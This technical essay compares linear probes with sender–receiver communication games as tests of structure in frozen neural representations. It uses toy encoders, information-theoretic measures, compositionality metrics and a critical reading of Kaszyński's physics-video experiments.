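# Linear Probes and Communication-Based Tests of Structure in Neural Representations

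## Two questions about a frozen representation

A neural network takes in an image, a video clip or a sentence as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the one before it. The list at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the input, and the network is called the *encoder*. Modern encoders learn from very large collections of images, video or text, and nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers will stand for. The representation of a clip of a bouncing ball may have a thousand entries, none of them labelled "elasticity", so researchers have to test whether it contains information about the ball's elasticity.

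Two kinds of test start from a *frozen* encoder, whose weights no longer change, so only the parts attached to it learn during the test. In the first, a researcher uses labels to train a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier or regression, to predict the property from the representation. In the second, the researcher attaches two cooperating modules. A *sender* turns the representation into a short message, and a *receiver* has to solve a task from that message. A successful probe shows that a very simple model can predict the property. The message test is harder to pass because the property has to fit into a few symbols, and the researcher can then check whether separate symbols stand for separate properties.

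The tests can disagree, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for information to be "in" a vector. Consider a toy example with numbers taken from the physics experiment in Kaszyński's *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026). A ball has an elasticity *e* and a friction *f*, each with one of five values, numbered 0 to 4. All 25 combinations are equally likely. Elasticity and friction are the *factors*, properties of the input that vary independently of each other. Encoder A outputs two numbers, *e* and *f*. Encoder B outputs 25 numbers, one for each combination, with a 1 for the combination that occurred and 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector).

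### What a linear probe measures

The standard form of the probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If *h* is the representation, the probe outputs

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are all that it learns. Each possible value of the property gets a score, a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This is a convex problem, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, since no learning signal flows back from the probe into the network.

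For a property with named values, the usual score is accuracy on examples the probe did not train on. For a numerical property, researchers fit a linear regression and report R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0.

The probing procedure is more settled than the interpretation of a good score. The score depends on the probe and its labelled dataset as well as on the encoder, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, includes all three in the definition of the measure. Researchers have taken high accuracy as evidence of a representation's "quality" or "readability", or of a property's "extractability", and low accuracy as evidence that the property is absent or unusable. Belinkov observes that researchers often use these terms without defining them precisely.

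Both encoders pass on the toy example. For encoder A, a probe can give elasticity value *k* the score *s*(*ke* − *k*²/2), where *s* is a large number. This score is linear in *e* and highest when *k* equals *e*. For encoder B, the probe only needs to act as a lookup table, with one weight connecting each of the 25 places to the elasticity of that combination. A probe trained on all 25 combinations reads both factors perfectly from either encoder.

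Now we withhold five combinations from training, chosen so that each elasticity and each friction occurs in exactly one of them (a Latin square pattern). The other 20 still contain every value four times. The gap does not affect the probe on encoder A, because what it learns about *e* = 3 from four frictions also holds for the fifth. On encoder B, the place for a withheld combination was 0 in every training example, so training never changed the weights attached to it. If those weights started at zero, the probe's output depends only on its constant *b*, and it gives the same answer for all five withheld balls. Each elasticity occurs once among the five, so that answer is right once, and accuracy falls to 20 per cent, which is chance. Random starting weights give the same figure on average.

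The two runs differ only in the probe's training set. Encoder A is *addressable*, meaning that elasticity has a known location where one can read or change it without affecting friction. Encoder B has no such location, and a probe trained on every combination does not reveal this.

### Information and its readers

Claude Shannon's information theory is the usual way to make "contains information" precise, but it does not distinguish the two encoders either. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. An elasticity with five equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the combination of elasticity and friction has log₂ 25, or 4.64. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much knowing *X* reduces the entropy of *Y*. Encoders A and B both carry 2.32 bits about elasticity and 2.32 about friction, the full entropy of each property.

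A third encoder shows the weakness more clearly. Encoder C outputs (*e* + *f*) mod 5 and (*e* + 2*f*) mod 5, where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. For a ball with *e* = 1 and *f* = 3, the outputs are 4 and 2. The scrambling is invertible, since subtracting the first output from the second gives the friction, and subtracting the second from twice the first gives the elasticity, again mod 5. Encoder C therefore also carries the full 2.32 bits about each factor, but a linear probe can extract none of it. For any fixed elasticity, each output takes all five values as the friction varies, so neither output alone gives any information about elasticity. A linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the two. Over the 25 combinations, its lowest possible cross-entropy is the same as from giving every elasticity a probability of one fifth, and the best linear regression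 has an R² of exactly 0.

The presence of information in Shannon's sense is therefore a weak property, since any invertible transformation preserves it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The digits hold more information than the picture, but they don't help a person who must quickly decide whether to flee.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing means estimating mutual information, one should use the most powerful probe available, because every probe gives only a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one. They take the example of BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector depending on its context. Under the mild assumption that no two of its vectors coincide, one could in principle recover the sentence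 from them. We therefore know before running any experiment that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. Probing with perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about BERT. They suggest that researchers care about ease of extraction, which they leave for others to define.

Their own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vector cannot carry less information. Yet on Turkish, the best of 50 deep probes trained for each estimate left about 0.36 bits of uncertainty over a word's part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. With limited training data, the probes could not extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

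A definition that takes the reader into account had appeared a few weeks earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020). One first names a class of readers 𝒱, for instance all linear classifiers. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

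Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that reader *f* assigns to the true value *y* when shown *x*, and *f*[∅](*y*) is the probability it assigns when shown nothing. The first term is the smallest average cross-entropy that readers in the class 𝒱 can reach without the input, and the second is the smallest they can reach with it. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the result is R² multiplied by the variance of *Y*. So the two ordinary probe scores, cross-entropy and R², both measure usable information for a linear reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls this quantity "observer-relative", and a claim that something is "decodable" is likewise incomplete unless it names the reader.

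For linear classifiers, the usable information about elasticity is 2.32 bits in encoder A and 0 in encoder C, as expected. It is also 2.32 bits in encoder B, because the definition uses the best linear reader over all 25 combinations, and the lookup table is a linear reader. A and B differ in how well a reader generalizes to combinations withheld from its training, which the definition does not measure. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information when the class of readers is simple enough, but they assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the cases of interest, and withholding combinations deliberately breaks that assumption.

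Usable information also behaves differently under computation. The *data-processing inequality* of Shannon's theory states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

Processing can lose information but never add any, though it can increase the amount that is usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes an unreadable message readable. Deep networks can also make information more usable. When Alain and Bengio put probes along a 50-layer image classifier, the error in naming the object fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block they probed, although no layer can contain more information about the object than the pixels do.

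In the message game, the message depends on the ball only through the representation, so by the inequality it cannot carry more Shannon information about elasticity than the representation does. If a receiver recovers the elasticity from the message, the representation contained it. If the receiver fails, the representation may still contain it, since the sender may have dropped it or failed to find it. The message can also be readable when the representation is not. A sender powerful enough to undo the scrambling of encoder C could transmit *e* and *f* in plain form, and a linear reader would then get 2.32 bits about elasticity from the message after getting none from the representation.

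### Through the bottleneck

All the receiver's information about the representation must pass through the channel from the sender, which is called a *bottleneck* because its capacity is limited. With *K* positions and *V* possible symbols in each, the sender has *V*ᴷ possible messages, so the channel carries at most *K* log₂ *V* bits per message. Two positions with five symbols each give 25 messages, or about 4.64 bits, which is exactly enough to give each of the 25 balls its own message.

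The receiver's task varies. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys referential games, in which the receiver picks out the object that the sender saw from a set of candidates. In the reconstruction game in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), the receiver must name every attribute of the input. Kaszyński's receiver gets messages about two balls and decides which is more elastic and which has more friction. In all of these games, the symbols start without meaning, and the sender and receiver settle on a code because it improves their score. The physics version is only partly learning without labels, although this kind of training is sometimes presented that way. The sender never sees a property value, but the receiver's training signal depends on the correct comparisons,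 and that signal shapes the sender.

The sender has to use discrete symbols because, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, a vector of real numbers would be one more layer, and sender and receiver would effectively be a single large network. Symbols keep the two networks separate, but they also make training harder. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a slight change in the sender's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol the same, so there is no way to tell from it which direction of change would improve the choice.

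One remedy is to reinforce choices that happened to lead to success, as Chaabouni and colleagues do for their sender. Another is the Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. During training the sender emits a blend of symbols in place of a single one. If the sender gives symbol *i* the probability π*ᵢ*, its share in the blend is

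$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The *g* terms are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the symbol with the largest share a fair draw from the sender's probabilities. The temperature τ controls how evenly the symbols are mixed. Suppose three symbols have noisy scores, log π*ᵢ* + *gᵢ*, of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their shares are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 at τ = 2, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the first symbol's share is above 0.99. A blend changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training works. Low temperatures bring the blend close to a single symbol but make the learning signal erratic, so training usually starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. In their experiments, Jang and colleagues switched to single symbols for evaluation. That switch matters here because a blend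 is a vector of real numbers, and the limit of 4.64 bits holds only for discrete symbols.

### Two codes for the same 25 balls

A sender and receiver can master the task with either of two very different codes. In the *plain code*, the first symbol gives the elasticity and the second the friction. In the *scrambled code*, the two symbols are the outputs of encoder C, (*e* + *f*) mod 5 and (*e* + 2*f*) mod 5. Both codes give each ball its own message and use every available message, and a receiver that has memorized either code answers every question about the 25 balls correctly.

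The plain code is *compositional* because each part of a message stands for one factor, and the meaning of the message is built from the meanings of its parts. The scrambled code is *holistic* because the message identifies the combination, but no part of it stands for a factor. A receiver trained on 20 messages of the plain code has seen every symbol used with the same meaning it has in the five withheld messages, so it can decode them. To do the same with the scrambled code, it would have to discover the arithmetic behind the code.

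*Positional disentanglement*, or PosDis, expresses the difference as a number. Chaabouni and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{PosDis} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(m_k; a_1^k) - I(m_k; a_2^k)}{H(m_k)}$$

where *mₖ* is the symbol in position *k*, and *a*₁ᵏ and *a*₂ᵏ are the factors about which that symbol carries most and second most information. They leave out positions where the symbol never varies. In the plain code, the first symbol carries 2.32 bits about elasticity, none about friction, and has an entropy of 2.32 bits. It scores 1, as does the second symbol, and PosDis is 1. In the scrambled code each symbol alone carries 0 bits about either factor, so PosDis is 0.

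Kaszyński credits the measure to Chaabouni and colleagues but divides by something else. The denominator is the position's largest mutual information with any factor, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero:

$$\frac{I(m_k; a_1^k) - I(m_k; a_2^k)}{I(m_k; a_1^k) + \varepsilon}$$

The two versions agree on the plain and scrambled codes but differ when a symbol is mostly noise. Suppose that in nine scenes out of ten the lighting sets the first symbol, at random among the five, and that in the tenth scene the symbol gives the elasticity. The symbol then matches the elasticity 28 per cent of the time, against 20 by chance. It carries 0.026 bits about elasticity and none about friction, and its entropy is still 2.32 bits. Dividing 0.026 by the entropy gives 0.011, while dividing it by the largest mutual information, which is also 0.026, gives 1. If the second symbol encodes friction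 in the same way, dividing by the largest mutual information gives the whole message a score of 1, although it carries only about 0.05 of the 4.64 bits. With real data the result would be less clean, because mutual information estimated from a few hundred scenes has a random error of about this size.

Neither version checks that the message covers all the factors. A sender that gives the elasticity twice scores 1 on both and transmits nothing about friction. A high PosDis should therefore be reported with the accuracy and the raw number of bits. In one of Kaszyński's runs, where the encoder was not frozen, PosDis reached 0.993 but accuracy on withheld combinations was 33.7 per cent. He attributes this to a decomposition that was compositional but irrelevant to the task. That may be right, but a message that carried very little information could also produce a high PosDis.

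The older measure is *topographic similarity*, which rests on the idea that similar meanings should get similar messages. One takes every pair of inputs, measures how far apart the inputs are and how far apart their messages are, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

$$\mathrm{TopSim} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(d_{\text{meaning}}(x_i, x_j),\; d_{\text{message}}(m_i, m_j)\right)$$

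Topographic similarity depends heavily on the choice of distances. Chaabouni and colleagues compare inputs by how many attribute values they share, and messages by the number of edits that turn one into the other. With these distances, the plain code scores 1 and the scrambled code scores −0.5, because in that code two balls that share a factor never share a symbol. Kaszyński compares inputs by adding up their differences in elasticity and friction, so values 0 and 4 are further apart than 0 and 1, but compares messages only by counting differing symbols. The plain code then scores only 0.61, even though it is as compositional as a two-symbol code can be, and the scrambled code scores −0.31. A topographic similarity of 0.6 could therefore mean a fully compositional code with Kaszyński's distances, but only a half-structured one with those of Chaabouni and colleagues.

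Even with the same distances, PosDis and topographic similarity give high scores to different things. Chaabouni and colleagues showed this with small artificial languages. One uses two symbols for the first attribute and a third for the second. Its PosDis is 1 and its topographic similarity is 0.82. In another, every symbol has a fixed meaning but can appear in different positions, and PosDis is 0.43.

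### Why the receiver is replaced

The task doesn't favour the plain code over the scrambled one, so researchers who want structured messages usually add a pressure towards them. The most common is *iterated learning*, an idea from the study of how human languages evolve. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which a participant learned 27 random strings as names for 27 moving coloured shapes and then had to reproduce them. The next participant learned from those answers, including the mistakes. Changes survive only if later learners can pick them up, and the language as a whole becomes easier to learn.

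In the neural version, the researcher periodically replaces the receiver with an untrained one while the sender continues training. Kaszyński, for example, trains the sender with three receivers at once and resets all three every 40 passes through the data. The sender is penalized less after each reset if new receivers can learn its code quickly. Li and Bowling (2019) note in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* that this differs from classic iterated learning, where the language passes from speaker to speaker, because the same sender persists throughout. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, also rely on compositional languages being faster to learn, and report that repeated generations amplify this advantage.

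Li and Bowling first checked that structured codes are easier to teach. They wrote a perfectly compositional two-symbol language for 32 objects (eight colours, four shapes) and made 100 others by shuffling which message belonged to which object. New receivers learned the compositional language much faster. Then they let sender and receiver develop their own codes, in 1,000 runs that replaced the receiver every 6,000 training steps and 1,000 that kept the same receiver throughout. Communication succeeded about 97 per cent of the time either way, but topographic similarity rose to 0.59 on average when the receiver was replaced and fell to 0.51 when it was not.

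The gap is consistent but small, and the average code scored far below a perfect 1. The gap also complicates using messages to test representations, because the structure of the messages changed with the receiver's training schedule even though the inputs already separated colour and shape as cleanly as encoder A does.

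## Physical properties in video features, read by probes and by messages

Unlike Li and Bowling's sender, Kaszyński's senders receive features from large pretrained vision models, and nobody designed those features to list elasticity, friction or mass. He ran both tests on the same frozen features and wrote that linear probes "test whether information is present in a representation", while "communication tests whether it can be structured into compositional, reusable form". His experiment shows that messages can take such a form, but not that probes can't, because he left out the obvious comparison with a set of probes, one for each property. The paper dates from April 2026, and in June his author page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed no follow-up.

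### Scenes and encoders

In the ramp scenes, a simulated ball slides down a 70-degree slope onto flat ground. Kaszyński rendered 12 videos for each of the 25 combinations of elasticity and friction. He held out five combinations in the Latin square pattern described above, leaving 240 videos for training and 60 for testing. Individual frames reveal part of the physics, such as how high the ball bounces or how far it has slid.

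Friction is hard to see in the motion of a ball, because a rolling ball hardly slows down. In *CALIPER* (2026), a probing study of mass and friction, the correlation between friction and distance travelled was −0.39 for simulated boxes but +0.10 for spheres. On Kaszyński's ramp, a small four-layer image network scored 60.6 per cent on elasticity but was at chance on friction, so the communication game needed features from a stronger encoder.

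In the collision scenes, a moving sphere hits a stationary one that looks identical. The factors are the mass ratio, from 1 to 5, and the restitution, from 0.1 to 0.9. Restitution is the spheres' speed of separation divided by their speed of approach. The moving sphere arrives at a random speed between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. The 600 videos are split into 480 for training and 120 for testing. No single frame shows either factor, because both have to be inferred from how the speeds change at the impact.

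DINOv2 is an image model that processes each frame separately and outputs 384 numbers per frame. V-JEPA 2 is a video model that processes the frames together and, after averaging over the image area, outputs 1,024 numbers per time step. It was trained on over a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. According to *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which also tries to extract discrete symbols from V-JEPA 2, models of this family have no pixel decoder, so observers cannot judge what the encoder has learned by looking at reconstructed images.

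*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) gave earlier evidence about V-JEPA by measuring surprise, the difference between the model's predicted representation of what came next in a video and the actual representation. This measure separated impossible events from possible ones better than chance, even for a model trained on a single week of video. The model's predictions are therefore consistent with some physics, but the result doesn't show whether a particular quantity, such as a mass ratio, can be read from its features.

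### The comparison game

A sender is a small network that summarizes the features of one video over time and outputs a message of two symbols, each from a set of five. The receiver gets the messages about two videos and answers one question about each factor. The sender receives no input from the other video, so its message can describe only the video it was given.

Training runs for 400 passes through the data, with the receiver resets described above, while the Gumbel-Softmax temperature falls from 2.0 to 0.5. A small extra term in the training objective keeps each message position from using the same symbol for every input.

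Kaszyński's best results come from a larger version with four senders. Each sees a quarter of the video and contributes two symbols, so the full message has eight. That allows 390,625 different messages, or 18.6 bits, which is four times the number of bits needed to distinguish the 25 combinations. The message can hold far less information than a feature vector, but its capacity is no longer tight for this task.

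The table gives the four-sender accuracy on held-out combinations, averaged over 20 runs (80 for DINOv2 on the ramp). The last column is for what Kaszyński calls the "oracle", a network he trained to answer from the features without messages.

| Scene | Encoder | Messages | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | DINOv2 | 98.3% | about 90% |
| Ramp | V-JEPA 2 | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| Collision | DINOv2 | 77.7% | 78.7% |
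| Collision | V-JEPA 2 | 87.4% | 88.0% |

As expected, DINOv2 was slightly ahead on the ramp, where separate frames are informative, and V-JEPA 2 led by almost ten points on collisions, where they are not. A larger DINOv2 with as many parameters as V-JEPA 2 did no better on collisions. With only two symbols per video, the encoders were statistically indistinguishable on both scenes, so a narrow channel can hide a difference between representations that shows up with a wider one.

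### The oracle is not a ceiling

Kaszyński treats the oracle as the most that the features allow, and concludes that the V-JEPA 2 messages reach 99.3 per cent of that limit on collisions. However, the ramp messages score more than eight points above the ramp oracle, and the linear probe on V-JEPA 2's collision features scores 92.6 per cent on the comparison task, against 88.0 for the oracle. By the data-processing inequality, a message cannot contain more information about the ball than the features do, so either the oracle falls short of what the features allow or the scores measure different things.

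The game's accuracy appears to be a joint score, which counts a pair of videos as correct only if both answers are right. With DINOv2 features, the collision oracle was right about restitution 95.0 per cent of the time and about the mass ratio 84.2 per cent of the time, yet its overall score was 78.7 per cent. That is well below the average of the two, 89.6 per cent, and close to the 80.0 per cent expected for getting both right if errors were independent. Some of the paper's two-property games also produce scores near 33 per cent, which would be much worse than guessing if chance were 50 per cent but makes sense if chance is 25 per cent. The paper isn't fully consistent, since it gives 50 per cent as the chance level for a game about two visual properties.

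The collision results are no longer puzzling if the probe scores count single answers. If errors are independent and equally frequent on both questions, a joint score of 88.0 per cent corresponds to 93.8 per cent on each. The linear probe scored slightly below that, at 92.6 per cent, as did a probe using a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), at 93.6 per cent. Kaszyński doesn't state how he scored the probes, but the figures fit single-answer scoring well.

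That explanation does not work for the ramp results. Even if the message scores there counted single answers, the equivalent figures for the oracle would be 94.9 per cent with DINOv2 and 93.0 with V-JEPA 2, still below the messages' 98.3 and 95.1. The oracle is therefore another trained reader, and a weaker one than four senders and a receiver, possibly because it averages over the whole video, while each sender summarizes its own quarter and so preserves more of the order of events. Pimentel and colleagues' probes on BERT fell short in the same way. The 99.3 per cent figure compares two imperfect readers, so it does not measure how much physics V-JEPA 2's features contain.

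### What the messages lose

On the comparison task, the two probes scored 92.6 and 93.6 per cent, and the messages scored 87.4. If all three scores are measured the same way, the messages are five or six points less accurate. But if the message score requires both questions to be answered correctly, while the probes are scored on each question separately, 87.4 corresponds to about 93.5 per cent per question, which is about as accurate as the probes.

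A second task avoids this problem because it has only one question, which is whether the struck sphere will leave the collision faster than the dataset median. Kaszyński froze his best senders and trained a small network to answer from their messages. It was right 88.7 per cent of the time with messages based on V-JEPA 2 and 78.5 per cent with messages based on DINOv2. A network of the same kind reached 94.6 per cent from the raw V-JEPA 2 features. In the direct comparison of methods, the linear probe scored 95.2 per cent and the MLP probe 94.4. The MLP probe did no better than the linear one, so the information must already be in a form that a weighted sum can use.

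When the predictor is given messages, it receives 40 numbers (eight symbols, each a one-hot vector of length five) instead of 1,024. Kaszyński's claim that messages compress the features 25 times comes from this ratio. The compression is far greater in bits, since 1,024 32-bit numbers occupy 32,768 bits and the message occupies at most 18.6.

Kaszyński puts the gap of 5.9 points between messages and raw features down to discretization. The physics of the collision suggests a different explanation. In an ideal head-on collision, the struck sphere leaves with speed

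$$v_B = \frac{1 + r}{1 + m}\, v_A$$

where *r* is the restitution, *m* the mass ratio and *v*_A the speed of the arriving sphere. The game asks about *r* and *m* but never about *v*_A, so the senders have no reason to transmit it. For arrival speeds spread evenly over the range in the dataset, a predictor that knew *r* and *m* exactly and nothing about *v*_A would be right about 89.5 per cent of the time. The messages' 88.7 is almost as good. The raw features also show how fast the first sphere was moving, and a reader can use that to go higher.

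Another of Kaszyński's experiments supports this explanation. He gave the predictor a velocity along with the message and tested it on combinations of velocity and physical properties that it had not seen. It scored 91.5 per cent, against 92.4 for the same setup with raw features, so supplying the velocity shrank the gap to less than a percentage point. When he varied the velocity and held the message fixed, the predictions moved in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.780. The senders had mostly left out information that the game did not reward. In general, a property's absence from a message may reflect the questions more than the representation.

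Features can predict an outcome well even when a probe reads a relevant property from them poorly. In the clean scene of *CALIPER*, DINOv2 features scored 0.983 for predicting the outcome after calibration, but a probe for friction reached an R² of only about 0.35.

### Asking a new question of an old message

In his main test of reuse, Kaszyński froze a two-symbol sender trained on the ramp game and trained a new receiver to judge whether ball A's elasticity is greater than ball B's friction, both on the five-step scale. The receiver has to take elasticity from one message and friction from the other. It was right 93.8 per cent of the time on held-out combinations. Two-symbol senders trained from scratch on the new question averaged 92.2 per cent, and senders with a single symbol drawn from a set of 25, which forces a holistic code, averaged 87.5 per cent.

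The frozen sender had an advantage, because Kaszyński picked one whose two positions stood for different properties, while the fresh two-symbol senders had whatever codes their training produced. The holistic senders' results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points against 0.7 for the frozen sender, so a few failed runs may account for much of the deficit. And the holistic senders trained on the new question from the start, so testing whether a compositional code transfers better would require also freezing a holistic sender after the original game and training a new receiver on its messages.

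Zeroing the symbols gives more direct evidence of structure. Kaszyński replaced one symbol at a time with zeros and recorded how far accuracy on the mixed question fell. It fell by 14.7 points without A's elasticity symbol and by 15.2 without B's friction symbol. For the two symbols irrelevant to the question, it fell by 0.4 and 2.9 points.

Zeroing the symbol lowered accuracy by 15 points, to about the level expected of a receiver with no information about the property in question. A receiver with information about B's friction but none about A's elasticity can still often guess correctly, because A's elasticity cannot exceed B's friction when that friction is at its highest, and probably does when it is at its lowest. The best possible guess is right 76 per cent of the time when ties count as "no", and 80 per cent when there are no ties. After zeroing, accuracy was about 79 per cent in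 both cases, so the receiver had been getting practically all its information about the property from that one symbol.

Reuse worked less well when the scene changed. A sender trained on the ramp, paired with a new receiver trained on balls dropped straight onto flat ground, reached 42.3 per cent. On these scenes a random sender reached 32.7 per cent and the oracle 52.6, so training on the ramp supplied only about half of the possible gain. Kaszyński reports that the sender captured 80 per cent of the oracle's score, a figure that does not subtract the random sender's score. When he applied a frozen collision sender to videos from a different collision dataset, six of its eight symbols hardly ever changed, and a predictor of the outcome reached 67.6 per cent, with chance at 50.

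### Real objects

Kaszyński also trained senders and receivers on Physics 101, a collection of 15,190 clips of 101 real objects with measured masses. He first used probes to choose a scenario. For objects hanging from a spring, where a heavier object stretches the spring further, a probe on V-JEPA 2 features compared the masses of objects it wasn't trained on with an AUC of 0.905. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. DINOv2 features from a single frame gave 0.819, and the object's volume alone gave 0.761. For objects falling or sliding down a ramp, DINOv2 did better than V-JEPA 2. He chose the spring scenario, which has 206 trials.

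Using messages based on V-JEPA 2, comparisons of mass among 20 unfamiliar objects were correct 85.6 per cent of the time, averaged over ten runs, with chance at 50. Messages based on single DINOv2 frames gave 72.9 per cent. To check for shortcuts, Kaszyński tested unfamiliar objects of the same material as the training objects, and accuracy was 85.0 per cent. It was 80.1 per cent when he removed the part of mass that volume predicts. A classifier could identify the material from the frozen messages only 15.4 per cent of the time, with chance at 11. Together, these results are good evidence that the messages encode mass and not just appearance.

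The spring game has only one property, so its results are not evidence that different properties have different places in the message. Zeroing the output of one of the two senders lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and zeroing the other lowered it by 2.1, so one sender carried more of the information about mass. To test for separation, he used the falling objects and estimated their restitution from the height of the bounce. The receivers got both mass and restitution right between 50.8 and 55.0 per cent of the time, depending on the number of senders. This is well above the joint chance level of 25 per cent but far below the accuracy in simulation. The highest average PosDis was 0.483, compared with 0.999 on the simulated ramp.

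### Can one message give a value?

Kaszyński reports one clear failure of reuse. He froze another ramp sender with well-separated positions and trained new readers for three tasks. They reached 81.8 per cent accuracy on the original game and 89.8 per cent on the mixed question. But when the task was to identify which of the five elasticity values a ball had from its message alone, accuracy was only 23 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. He concludes that the messages encode relations between inputs rather than absolute values.

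That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design. The sender sees one ball at a time, so its message cannot encode a relation to another ball. If a receiver can tell from two messages which ball is more elastic, each message must carry information about its own ball's elasticity. One could recover the value by comparing the message with those of five reference balls of known elasticity and counting how many the receiver judges less elastic. The mixed question is stronger evidence, because answering it requires placing elasticity and friction on a common scale.

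Naming a value is harder than comparing two, but not by enough to explain the result. Suppose a message only separated elasticities 0 and 1 from 2, 3 and 4. A reader that guessed when the messages matched would get 80 per cent of comparisons between balls of different elasticity right, and it could still name the value 40 per cent of the time. Kaszyński's real-video results also contradict his conclusion, because a reader of frozen messages put single objects into the right one of five mass ranges 69.9 per cent of the time.

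The held-out combinations may explain the 23 per cent. For each friction value, exactly one elasticity is missing from training, and that elasticity is always the right answer in the test. A reader that uses both symbols can learn in training that the missing value never goes with that friction, and so rule out the correct answer. This error affects comparisons less, because choosing a neighbouring value usually doesn't change the order of two balls. Testing the reader on new videos of combinations seen in training would show whether this is the cause.

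Pretrained video features contain absolute values, though these are harder to extract than comparisons. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained separate readers for elasticity, viscosity and friction on frozen features, with 10,000 simulated videos for each property. The readers are more flexible than linear probes because they learn which parts of the video to weight and then apply a small neural network. With V-JEPA 2, comparisons of elasticity reached an AUC of 1.00, and predictions of its absolute value had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. For friction, the AUC was 0.97 and the correlation was 0.87.

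The gap between comparing values and estimating them grew as the videos became less like the training set. On real footage of bouncing balls, the elasticity comparisons still had an AUC of 0.99, while the correlation for absolute values fell to 0.37. A reader can therefore often rank two balls by elasticity even when it estimates the elasticity of each poorly. The gap is still a matter of degree, and the simulated ramp is the easy case.

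### A bank of probes

Kaszyński argues for messages over probes even though probes are usually more accurate. He says a probe's output gives no way to ask about one property at a time, remove one factor, or answer a mixed question without retraining. He describes the message as an "addressable" interface and considers this worth losing about five points of accuracy.

This is true of a single probe trained to give a single answer, such as whether the struck sphere will be fast, but not of two probes, the first trained on elasticity and the second on friction. Their outputs form a message of two numbers, and the training labels determine what each number means. One can read friction from the second number, and remove elasticity by setting the first to zero, which leaves the second unchanged. For the mixed question, one compares the first probe's output for ball A with the second probe's output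 for ball B. This takes no further training if both probes predict values on the scale from 0 to 4. Kaszyński did not run this baseline.

His own figures suggest that it would do well. A linear probe for elasticity on the DINOv2 ramp features had an R² of 0.953. If its errors were normally distributed, rounding its predictions to the nearest step would give the right value for about nine balls in ten, compared with 23 per cent from the messages. There is also evidence from language models that separately trained probes are specific to their concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), linear probes on two small language models were almost perfect on the concepts they had been trained on and at chance on unrelated ones.

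One could object that the probes need labels for the properties and the sender does not. But the correct comparisons already train the receiver, and a linear probe can learn from exactly the same answers. For each property, one fits

$$P(\text{A has more than B}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h_A - h_B)\right)$$

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the two representations and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. After training, *w* · *h* is a score for a single ball, even though the probe only ever learned from pairs. The scores for elasticity and friction may be on different scales, so the mixed question would need a small extra reader to line them up. Kaszyński's messages needed a new receiver for that question too.

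*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a different argument for messages. A researcher using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, whereas with a channel the agent decides what to transmit and the researcher observes the result. This is an advantage when the task leaves the choice of properties open. In the physics game, however, the researcher made that choice by writing the two questions, and the senders left out a quantity as prominent as the speed of the arriving sphere.

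A stronger version of the addressability claim concerns changes inside the network. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), even a combination of neurons that predicts a concept well does not tell us how to alter the activations so that only the model's judgment about that concept changes. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found this problem in V-JEPA 2. They trained a linear probe to predict the direction of motion of a single ball in simulated videos. Then they removed the component that the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes performed no better than chance.

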